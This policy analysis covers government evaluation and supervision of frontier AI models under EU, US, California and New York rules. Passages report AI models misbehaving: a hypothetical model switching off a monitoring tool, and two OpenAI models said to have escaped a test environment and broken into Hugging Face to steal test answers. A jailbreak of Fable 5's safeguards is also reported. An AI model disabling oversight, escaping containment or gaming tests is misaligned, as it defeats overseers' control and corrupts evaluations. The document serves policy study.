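Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. The first is to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has requested isn't enough. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office. The second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require any suspicion that the developer has broken a rule. For example, if the panel learned of a new way to misuse such models, the Office could evaluate one even if its developer had done everything it promised.

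The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. Any request for access must include the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists the kinds of access officials may request. They may ask to use the model through an API (the interface that software developers use), or for access to its source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is responding. Officials can get all the access the company's own employees have, and more. With the weights, for example, an evaluator could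 remove the model's refusals and test what information it can provide.

The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model must respond. Without these rules, a developer could formally grant full access but provide a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

The Commission can also order a developer to disable any logging that would record what the evaluators do. If the developer could read the evaluators' questions, it would learn which dangers worried them and could adjust the model before they finished. But without logs, the developer would find it harder to tell whether anyone had stolen its weights. The Commission may order this only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation, which gives the developer grounds to ask for a narrower order.

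The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can select them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the candidate has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one. The Commission may end an appointment over an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

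A company can release a model without waiting for any of this. But if the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has prima facie evidence of a breach, it can order interim measures that keep the model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings.

### Can European officials enter the building?

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's rules on evaluations gives officials a right to enter a company's premises. Employee-level access comes closest to such a right. If a company lets its staff handle model weights only in a locked room, officials with the same access would presumably have to work there too. If the company refused to let them in, the Commission could fine it but couldn't force entry.

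Article 69 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets the European Commission inspect a very large platform or search engine on its premises. Inspectors can enter the premises, examine and copy records, seal rooms during the inspection, and require staff to explain how the company's algorithms work. If the company resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, with a judge's authorisation where national law requires it.

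The AI Office may have an indirect route to similar powers. A 2019 EU regulation lets national product-safety authorities enter business premises and make unannounced inspections. The AI Act gives the AI Office the same powers over an AI system when one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, as with many chatbots. But these powers exist to check the system, so a developer could challenge an inspection whose real purpose was to examine how it had tested the model.

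The lack of a power to enter a company's premises matters little for testing a model, because evaluators can do most of the work remotely. It matters more if the Commission suspects that a company has hidden an unfavourable result. Officials who arrive unannounced can copy the records as they are, while a written request with a deadline gives the company time to alter them.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

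No federal law requires a developer to let the government test a model before release. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, who can stop cooperating at any time. It has no authority to restrict a model. (The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.)

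President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a second voluntary route, led by the security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was good at biology but poor at hacking might therefore not qualify. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which the government helps select. The public may wait longer than those 30 days.

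The order does not specify what happens if a review takes more than 30 days. Because participation is voluntary, a developer could lawfully release its model on the thirty-first day, or without any review. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The administration finished the framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that the framework exempts open-source models. If so, it leaves out the models that are hardest to withdraw, since a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

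### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a mandatory directive to Anthropic. It required the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including access by foreigners inside the United States and by Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

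Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It adds that the US government was among those that red-teamed the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that the officials who received the report about the jailbreak had taken no part in those tests. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. The government published no findings, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

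Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, after nineteen days. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated in private, so the terms give other developers little guidance.

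On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government had already withdrawn one company's models and delayed another's, even though the voluntary framework didn't exist yet.

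Critics on the left and right call the result a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the order as creating an involuntary approval regime. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but a company that has just watched a rival lose its main product overnight isn't really free to refuse. Governments can also relabel what they do, and a law that covered only "mandatory" government testing would miss this arrangement.

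The legal basis is also weak. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits for AI models without authority from an existing or new law. Export control law is an existing authority, but the Atlantic Council considers it a poor fit because export controls on AI normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, rather than a whole service for a whole class of people.

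### Proposals for mandatory testing

OpenAI wants Congress to require that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

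Sexton proposes that the government or a licensed IVO test a model and decide whether it is safe to release. A model that failed would stay off the market. Decisions to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible as far as possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

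The table compares these proposals with current practice.

| | Must the developer take part? | Can the government stop a release? | What happens if the government is late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation on demand | Yes, or face a fine | Yes, under separate enforcement powers | Release doesn't depend on the evaluation |
| CAISI agreements | No | No | The developer can release the model |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Not under the order | The order has no rule, so the developer can release the model |
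| Export controls on Anthropic | Yes | Yes, even after release | The restriction stays until the government lifts it |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, once CAISI has capacity | No | The developer can release the model without penalty |
| Sexton's proposal | Yes | Yes | He proposes no rule |

The last column is important. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that OpenAI's proposal would automatically permit a release if the evaluators missed their deadline. If four developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI had staff for two evaluations, the other two models could be released untested. The duty would be weakest when the evaluators were busiest, and a government that disliked it could undo it by cutting CAISI's budget.

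The opposite rule, requiring a developer to wait until the government finishes, would let an official block a model by doing nothing. Khan suggests a time-limited extension. For example, a law could allow 30 days for the evaluation and one 15-day extension if CAISI gives written reasons. The period should start only when the evaluators have working access, because otherwise a developer could use up the time with technical delays.

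Khan also doubts that an evaluation counts as a gate if the evaluator can't withhold permission. She describes OpenAI's version as closer to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. That would still be useful, since few companies would want to release a model unchanged after publishing a government finding that it helps people make pathogens. But disclosure works less well on a developer that is falling behind its competitors or has little reputation to protect, and liability after a catastrophe comes too late.

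### Inspection visits and continuous supervision

Testing before release shows what a model can do at one moment. It reveals little about a model that the company uses only internally, or about what happens to a released model's safeguards six months later. Inspectors who visit regularly can check both. On a scheduled visit they might sample test logs, interview staff and compare what they find with the company's framework, much as the Illinois auditor will.

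Wills proposes a more demanding approach, supervision, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. He defines supervision as broad powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Congress or another legislature would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. They would start by spreading good safety practices among companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

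The most familiar example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they have their own offices and see daily operations. Bank supervision is probably a closer model for AI, because most of the evidence is digital. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Some bank supervisors work permanently in the banks' offices, though British ones mostly don't. Their location matters less than having the same people follow the same company all year.

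Suppose inspectors visit an AI developer every March. In June, the company lets an unreleased model edit its own training code, and in August an engineer notices that the model has switched off a monitoring tool. The team turns the tool back on and discusses the problem in a chat channel that it later deletes. The next March, the inspectors find a working monitor and a neat set of test reports. A supervisor who read that channel and attended the team's meetings would have learned of the problem in August and could have asked whether the company should keep using the model.

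Events like this have begun to concern the US government. In October 2026, three federal agencies, including NIST, published voluntary guidance on AI agents that take significant uninstructed actions during training or evaluation. The guidance also covers near misses. These are easily forgotten between annual visits, because nobody was harmed and the team has a deadline to meet.

Supervisors would also learn of research that nobody thought to request, such as the uplift study in the earlier example. A supervisor who attended the biology team's weekly meeting would hear about the study while the researchers were still planning it.

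A company can still hide things from supervisors. Its managers can talk in private, and it decides how to organise the huge amount of information that supervisors receive. But keeping up a false account for a year is harder than preparing for a visit on a known date.

### Staffing and capture

Khan counts about five frontier developers in the United States. If each had a supervisory team as large as the Federal Reserve's, the government would need 75 to 100 supervisors. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* (Sexton gives $15 million). If CAISI spent all $10 million on supervisors, it would have $100,000 to $133,000 for each, far less than a leading AI company pays, and nothing left for computers. CAISI also has no permanent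 director. One lasted a few days in the spring, and the next resigned after a few months.

Congress could solve much of this with money. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, a small sum compared with what developers spend. OpenAI proposes faster hiring and temporary government posts for industry researchers. Khan replies that faster hiring doesn't close the pay gap, though she notes that running evaluations takes far less computing power than training a model. Wills thinks some experts will accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions, which is plausible for a team of a hundred.

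Hiring from industry creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. Supervisors may hope to work for the company later, or may start to think like the people they meet every day. Continuous supervision increases this risk because it depends on close relationships and private judgement.

To limit capture, bank and nuclear regulators can move supervisors between companies every few years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and have one team examine the same issue at every company. An AI regulator could do all of this, although a long waiting period would put off some of the experts it most needs. Capture can also happen through the tests themselves. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI work with developers to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan warns that whoever defines such a measure also defines what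 counts as dangerous. She accepts that industry must contribute, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final say.

### Secrecy, discretion and political misuse

Government evaluators have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. A published test for bioweapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the entire American framework is secret, and CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on some systems, a change that members of Congress began to question in August. Without this information, the public can't tell whether an evaluation was done carefully.

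De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, shows how the government can disclose what triggers a review without revealing how it tests. For decades, it has published the thresholds that bring a product under export review, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI rule could publish the level of cyber capability that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret.

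Supervisors with access to model weights would also attract spies. The government can reduce this risk by examining the weights on the company's own machines and never taking a copy, which is a good reason for some on-site visits.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way over a similar jailbreak. No evidence shows that the officials acted out of hostility, but outsiders can't rule it out because the process was closed. Two former officials have since told the Associated Press that the administration asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an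 election. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials who control a company's revenue will extract concessions, including limits on what its models may say.

Critics on both sides therefore want legal limits. The Atlantic Council would have CAISI do the safety reviews and let the export control bureau restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. To suspend a widely used model, the government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and would have to send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Conner would add court review and possibly let Congress override the decision.

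European law already has some of these protections. Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and, on request, give the developer access to its file. Its power to order interim measures is less constrained, since the relevant article doesn't set an expiry date for them or require a hearing first.

These limits are compatible with supervision. Supervisors need wide freedom to decide which documents to read and which experiments to repeat, since nobody can list these in advance, but they don't need the same freedom to take a product away from millions of people. Officials can also abuse wide investigative powers by harassing a disfavoured company with excessive requests, but requiring reasons for each major request, as Article 92 does, would help. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information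 with CAISI if that information can lead to restrictions, and so argues that the threshold for a review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer.

### Public or private evaluators

Khan questions why American proposals rely so heavily on private assessors. The federal government uses them to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for it to check alone, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators could start sooner than a new private industry, wouldn't depend on developers for fees, and could work more closely with classified information. She accepts that a mixture of government and private evaluators may make sense later, as companies produce more versions and use more models internally.

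Defenders of private assessors worry that government evaluation would be slow and politicized. Sexton notes that developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. He also thinks private assessors could protect decisions from political pressure. But although the FRONTIER Act moves the examination out of government, it leaves the most sensitive decision, whether to impose emergency restrictions, to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee.

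The better choice depends on the task. An ordinary auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Finding out whether a model would help a hostile state attack a power grid may require classified information, which favours government. For work that needs rare expertise but no secrets, the EU's arrangement has advantages over both American models. The Commission can appoint private experts, who then don't need to please the developer to be hired again. They might want to please the Commission instead, which is perhaps why the regulation also requires the Commission to consider a candidate's previous appointments when judging independence.

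## Do companies avoid assessment duties by changing labels?

The four views rest on different guesses about how companies behave. People who favour functional definitions expect a developer to rename its red team if that would let it escape a disclosure duty. People who favour named documents expect large, closely watched companies to keep most of their published promises. Labels matter less under licensing and government inspection, but both are expensive, and the expense is easier to justify if relabelling is common.

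No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has renamed a test to escape a legal duty. There have been several disputes over how developers described their models, but a New York City law on hiring software has a longer record. Researchers and auditors have examined that record most closely, though it is only an analogy for frontier AI.

### New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. The requirements have applied in practice since July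 2023.

The law and its rules, collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), require the auditor to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, and to divide each rate by the highest one. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The auditor therefore needs data on the tool's selections and can't rely on the vendor's marketing material alone.

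The law is much looser about which tools need an audit. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, an employer does this if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

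Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring job applications. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors. The second gives the score and the interview 40% each and the work sample 20%. Because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, this bank doesn't need an audit as long as it never uses the score to overrule the other factors. Applicants to either bank can't see the weights, which the hiring managers may never have written down.

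This is a functional definition, so renaming the program wouldn't help either bank avoid the law. Its weakness is that the function depends on facts the employer controls and outsiders rarely learn. In practice, the employer decides whether the law covers it, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

### The 2024 study

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and their partners, measured how many employers had published anything in the law's first months. The researchers trained 155 students to act as job seekers and assigned them a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They didn't submit applications,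 so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

The study found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit report.

The researchers argue that nobody can conclude from this that companies are evading the law en masse. They coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no evidence that a company complied and can't tell whether the law applied to it. They list seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an unfavourable audit that it chose not to publish. It might have sent its notices by email or post,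 or put its documents where the students didn't find them.

We don't know how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool. If 5% did, all of them may have complied, since 5% published a report. If half did, about nine in ten of those broke the law. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, but they don't show how much weight each employer gives to a score.

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that worked with the researchers, emailed the employers to check the results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right, and the researchers had no power to inspect their hiring processes. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. It avoided the audit by changing what it did, which the law allows and may encourage.

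### Signs of avoidance in hiring

Some of the study's other findings are harder to explain innocently. Several employers posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers tools whose scores outweigh every other factor. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its software. It's unclear from the statements whether these employers misread the rules or hoped that readers would.

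The published results were also suspiciously good. American employment lawyers often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below it. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market would fail that test. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't publish the audit.

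This is the best evidence of deliberate avoidance under the law, though it is second-hand and the clients are anonymous. It is evidence of concealment rather than relabelling, because an employer that commissions an audit of a covered tool, hides the results and keeps using the tool has broken the law whatever it calls the audit.

Employers that don't publish audit results are probably trying to avoid discrimination suits. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit biased tools, but a published report of a low ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue under discrimination law. The city's maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $1,500 a day, which the researchers put at $547,500 over a year. A discrimination suit can cost far more, so a company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it is cheaper not to publish.

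The researchers' main proposal is to remove the employer's description from the definition. A law could cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Both banks in the example would then need an audit, but so would an employer that barely looks at the score, and it would have to pay for one.

### The State Comptroller's review

The city's own enforcement hasn't supplied the missing figure. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls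 to the city's hotline never reached the department.

The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. All 32 companies had published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The findings therefore don't measure how many employers had wrongly decided that they needed no audit.

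The comparison does show that defining an audit in detail doesn't guarantee enforcement. Two public bodies reviewed the same documents, and one found many more possible faults than the other. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it waited for complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Those steps are among the most likely to reveal whether employers are avoiding the law by misdescribing their tools. A regulator that doesn't look for hidden violations will tend to find few, so the city's reply isn't strong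 evidence that employers are complying.

### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

In two disputes in the spring of 2025, Google and OpenAI each cited its description of an AI model to explain why it hadn't published a safety document. Neither company had a legal duty to publish one at the time. Both had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but those commitments were voluntary.

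Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. A Google product director told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had done safety testing and red-teaming. Members of the public were already using the model, so the label had little to do with who was exposed to it. Google published a card about three weeks after the release, while the model was still in preview.

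OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, which is OpenAI's name for a similar document. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI later argued that the model was no more intelligent than its o3 model, which had a system card. This was a better reason than Google's, since a weaker model may add little danger. But OpenAI made the comparison itself and published no full report that readers could use to check it.

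These cases show that a description can delay or replace a disclosure, but not that either company chose the description for that purpose. Google had already called early versions of previous models "experimental", and competition to release models quickly would explain a late report without any plan to avoid one.

Such descriptions also matter less under current law. SB 53 uses training compute to determine whether a model is a frontier model, so it wouldn't matter if a developer considered the model less capable than its best one. Calling a release "experimental" could still exempt it from assessment duties, depending on how a law defines what triggers them.

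### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first serious allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned the meaning of a condition in OpenAI's safety framework, which matters because California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its framework, as Kodama and Chen note.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, including "High" and the more serious "Critical". A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but treated it as High as a precaution because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

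The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this classification brought further obligations. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the safeguards at issue, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them, and so had broken its own framework and the law.

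OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read to mean that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

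Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. That criticism seems fair, because OpenAI explained its reading in the same document where it relied on that reading, so nobody outside the company could question it before the model was public.

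Even on OpenAI's reading, it had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, along with the judgement of its own experts. The evidence in the system card points both ways:

- The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
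- CAISI found that it kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- Irregular, an outside security lab, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark that requires a model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

The interpretation mattered because OpenAI's existing precautions were limited. The company had monitored its internal use of coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. If High cyber capability alone triggered the duty, OpenAI's account suggests that it did not meet that duty.

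The case is still a poor example of a company avoiding assessment. OpenAI chose the more serious classification when it could have argued for the lower one. It also published unfavorable results, including six jailbreaks that worked on every test prompt in one red-teaming campaign. The case does show a weakness of laws that enforce a developer's own document. The developer can explain afterwards what its promise meant, and a regulator then has to prove that explanation wrong.

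### What has happened since

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating the February allegation. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court has publicly ruled on the allegation.

OpenAI's position became harder to defend for its later models in July, when two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. As Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found missing in February, and asked where the safeguards were. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex,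 an older model.

The attack also started a new argument about labels. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer when she asked whether they had. Johnston thought the models met a plain reading of the definition, but accepted that the wording left room for dispute. The definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified.

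California has so far relied on broader law. The state opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued the company on November 16. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court could rule on these allegations without deciding what OpenAI's framework meant in February or whether the July models were Critical. General laws are therefore a useful backstop when a company disputes a label, but they are usually enforced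 only after something has gone wrong.

### Frequency, motive and the missing data

The known cases can't show how common relabelling is. Outsiders notice when a company releases a model without a safety report, so the public disputes are mostly about released models. If a company renamed an internal red team and stopped reporting its results, probably only its employees would know. The laws are also new. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for four. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies ways firms could comply with the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose, but it reports little documentation of this in practice and often relies on examples from other fields.

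Widespread silence about whether the law applies is unlikely for frontier AI, so the example of the hiring law probably overstates that danger. The hiring law applies to a large and unknown number of employers, each of which judges its own use of a tool. Frontier laws apply to perhaps a dozen large developers, and a regulator can ask each of them how much compute it used. The closer parallel is a developer's decision about which tests belong to its framework. The developer controls that decision and outsiders can't see it, as with the weight a bank gives to a score.

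Nobody has published an internal message showing that a frontier developer chose a label to escape a duty. But developers have some of the same incentives as employers. California's complaint depends partly on what OpenAI knew about its models, and a company's own evaluations are an obvious source of evidence about what it knew. A developer that reads the complaint has a reason to test carefully, because it wants to avoid the next attack. It also has a reason to describe alarming results in milder terms or keep them out of formal assessments. Which reason is stronger may vary between companies.

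For the hiring law, the city could settle much of the question by randomly sampling 100 employers that have published no audit. It could ask each to demonstrate its software, then check whether the weight managers give the scores supports the employer's claim to be outside the law. If three of the 100 needed an audit, the low publication rate would mostly reflect employers the law doesn't cover. If 40 did, the definition would be failing, even if most of the 40 had made honest mistakes.

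For frontier AI, a regulator would need to compare what a developer reported with a complete list of the tests it ran on a model, including dates and results. Access logs and computing records would help the regulator check whether the list was complete. The most useful comparison would cover the months before and after a duty began. If the same staff kept running the same attacks under a new name, and the results disappeared from the reports, that would be strong evidence of relabelling. Emails about the change could show whether anyone intended it.

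The AI Office can already request such records from developers in Europe, and Illinois auditors may see some of them from 2028. Neither has to publish how many tests developers left out of their reports. An anonymous yearly total, broken down by reason, would reveal few trade secrets and give lawmakers their first real measure of the problem.

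## Which triggers and exceptions leave gaps?

A developer can avoid an assessment duty by renaming its tests. It can also arrange a release so that the duty starts late or not at all, for instance by describing its first customers as testers.

Some duties depend on the kind of company. From 2028, for example, Illinois will require every large developer to follow its own framework all year, whether or not it releases a model. Other duties apply only when a specific event occurs, usually a release, and the laws describe that event in different words.

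| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | "Placing on the market" | "Deploy" | "Deploy" | "Deploy" |
| Exception for testing | Research, development or prototyping before the model reaches the market | Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same, plus "researching" | Same as California |
| Exception for confidential release | None | None | None | Developer may delay publication for security reasons |
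| Internal use | Can count as placing on the market | Developer sends the state summaries of any assessment | Same | Developer sends regular summaries to the federal government |
| Who decides that a change is substantial | Developer first, and the AI Office can disagree | Developer | Developer | Developer, under federal criteria |

### Placing on the market and deployment

In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU by any route, including an API, a download or a cloud service. Putting the model inside an app counts too, so a company can't avoid the duty by selling only finished products. The Commission's interpretation will guide its enforcement but doesn't bind the courts.

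The American texts use "deploy". In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A model that a company offers only in Japan isn't on the EU market, but the company has deployed it under California's definition, which doesn't mention location.

The European triggering event also happens only once for each model, though developers must keep their risk assessments up to date afterwards. In the United States, a developer needs a new report each time it deploys a substantially modified version.

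None of the American texts defines "third party". Suppose a laboratory gives its model to its parent company, which offers it to the public. The laboratory could argue that it hasn't deployed the model, because the laws add the two companies' revenues together and so treat them as one business. The parent could argue that it isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model. A court would probably reject these arguments, since together they mean that nobody has to publish a report. A definition that treated affiliates as part of the developer would prevent the dispute.

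### Access for testing

All three American texts exclude access that the developer gives a third party for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model. Some exception of this kind is needed, because otherwise a developer would have to publish a report on its tests before giving outside testers the model.

The exception clearly covers a university team that gets the model for a month to test whether it helps novices make pathogens, but not a "beta test" with two million users who write emails and plan holidays. The word "primary" makes the cases in between unclear. The texts refer to the purpose of making the model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose matters more than the recipient's. That helps the developer, because it writes the contract and can state a purpose there. A regulator would have to look beyond the contract at facts such as whether the developer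 set the tasks, whether it collected the results, and whether recipients could use the output in their own business.

The Illinois General Assembly added "researching" to the list, but the term covers only research on the model itself. A laboratory that studies how the model reasons would qualify, but one that uses the model to design drugs would not.

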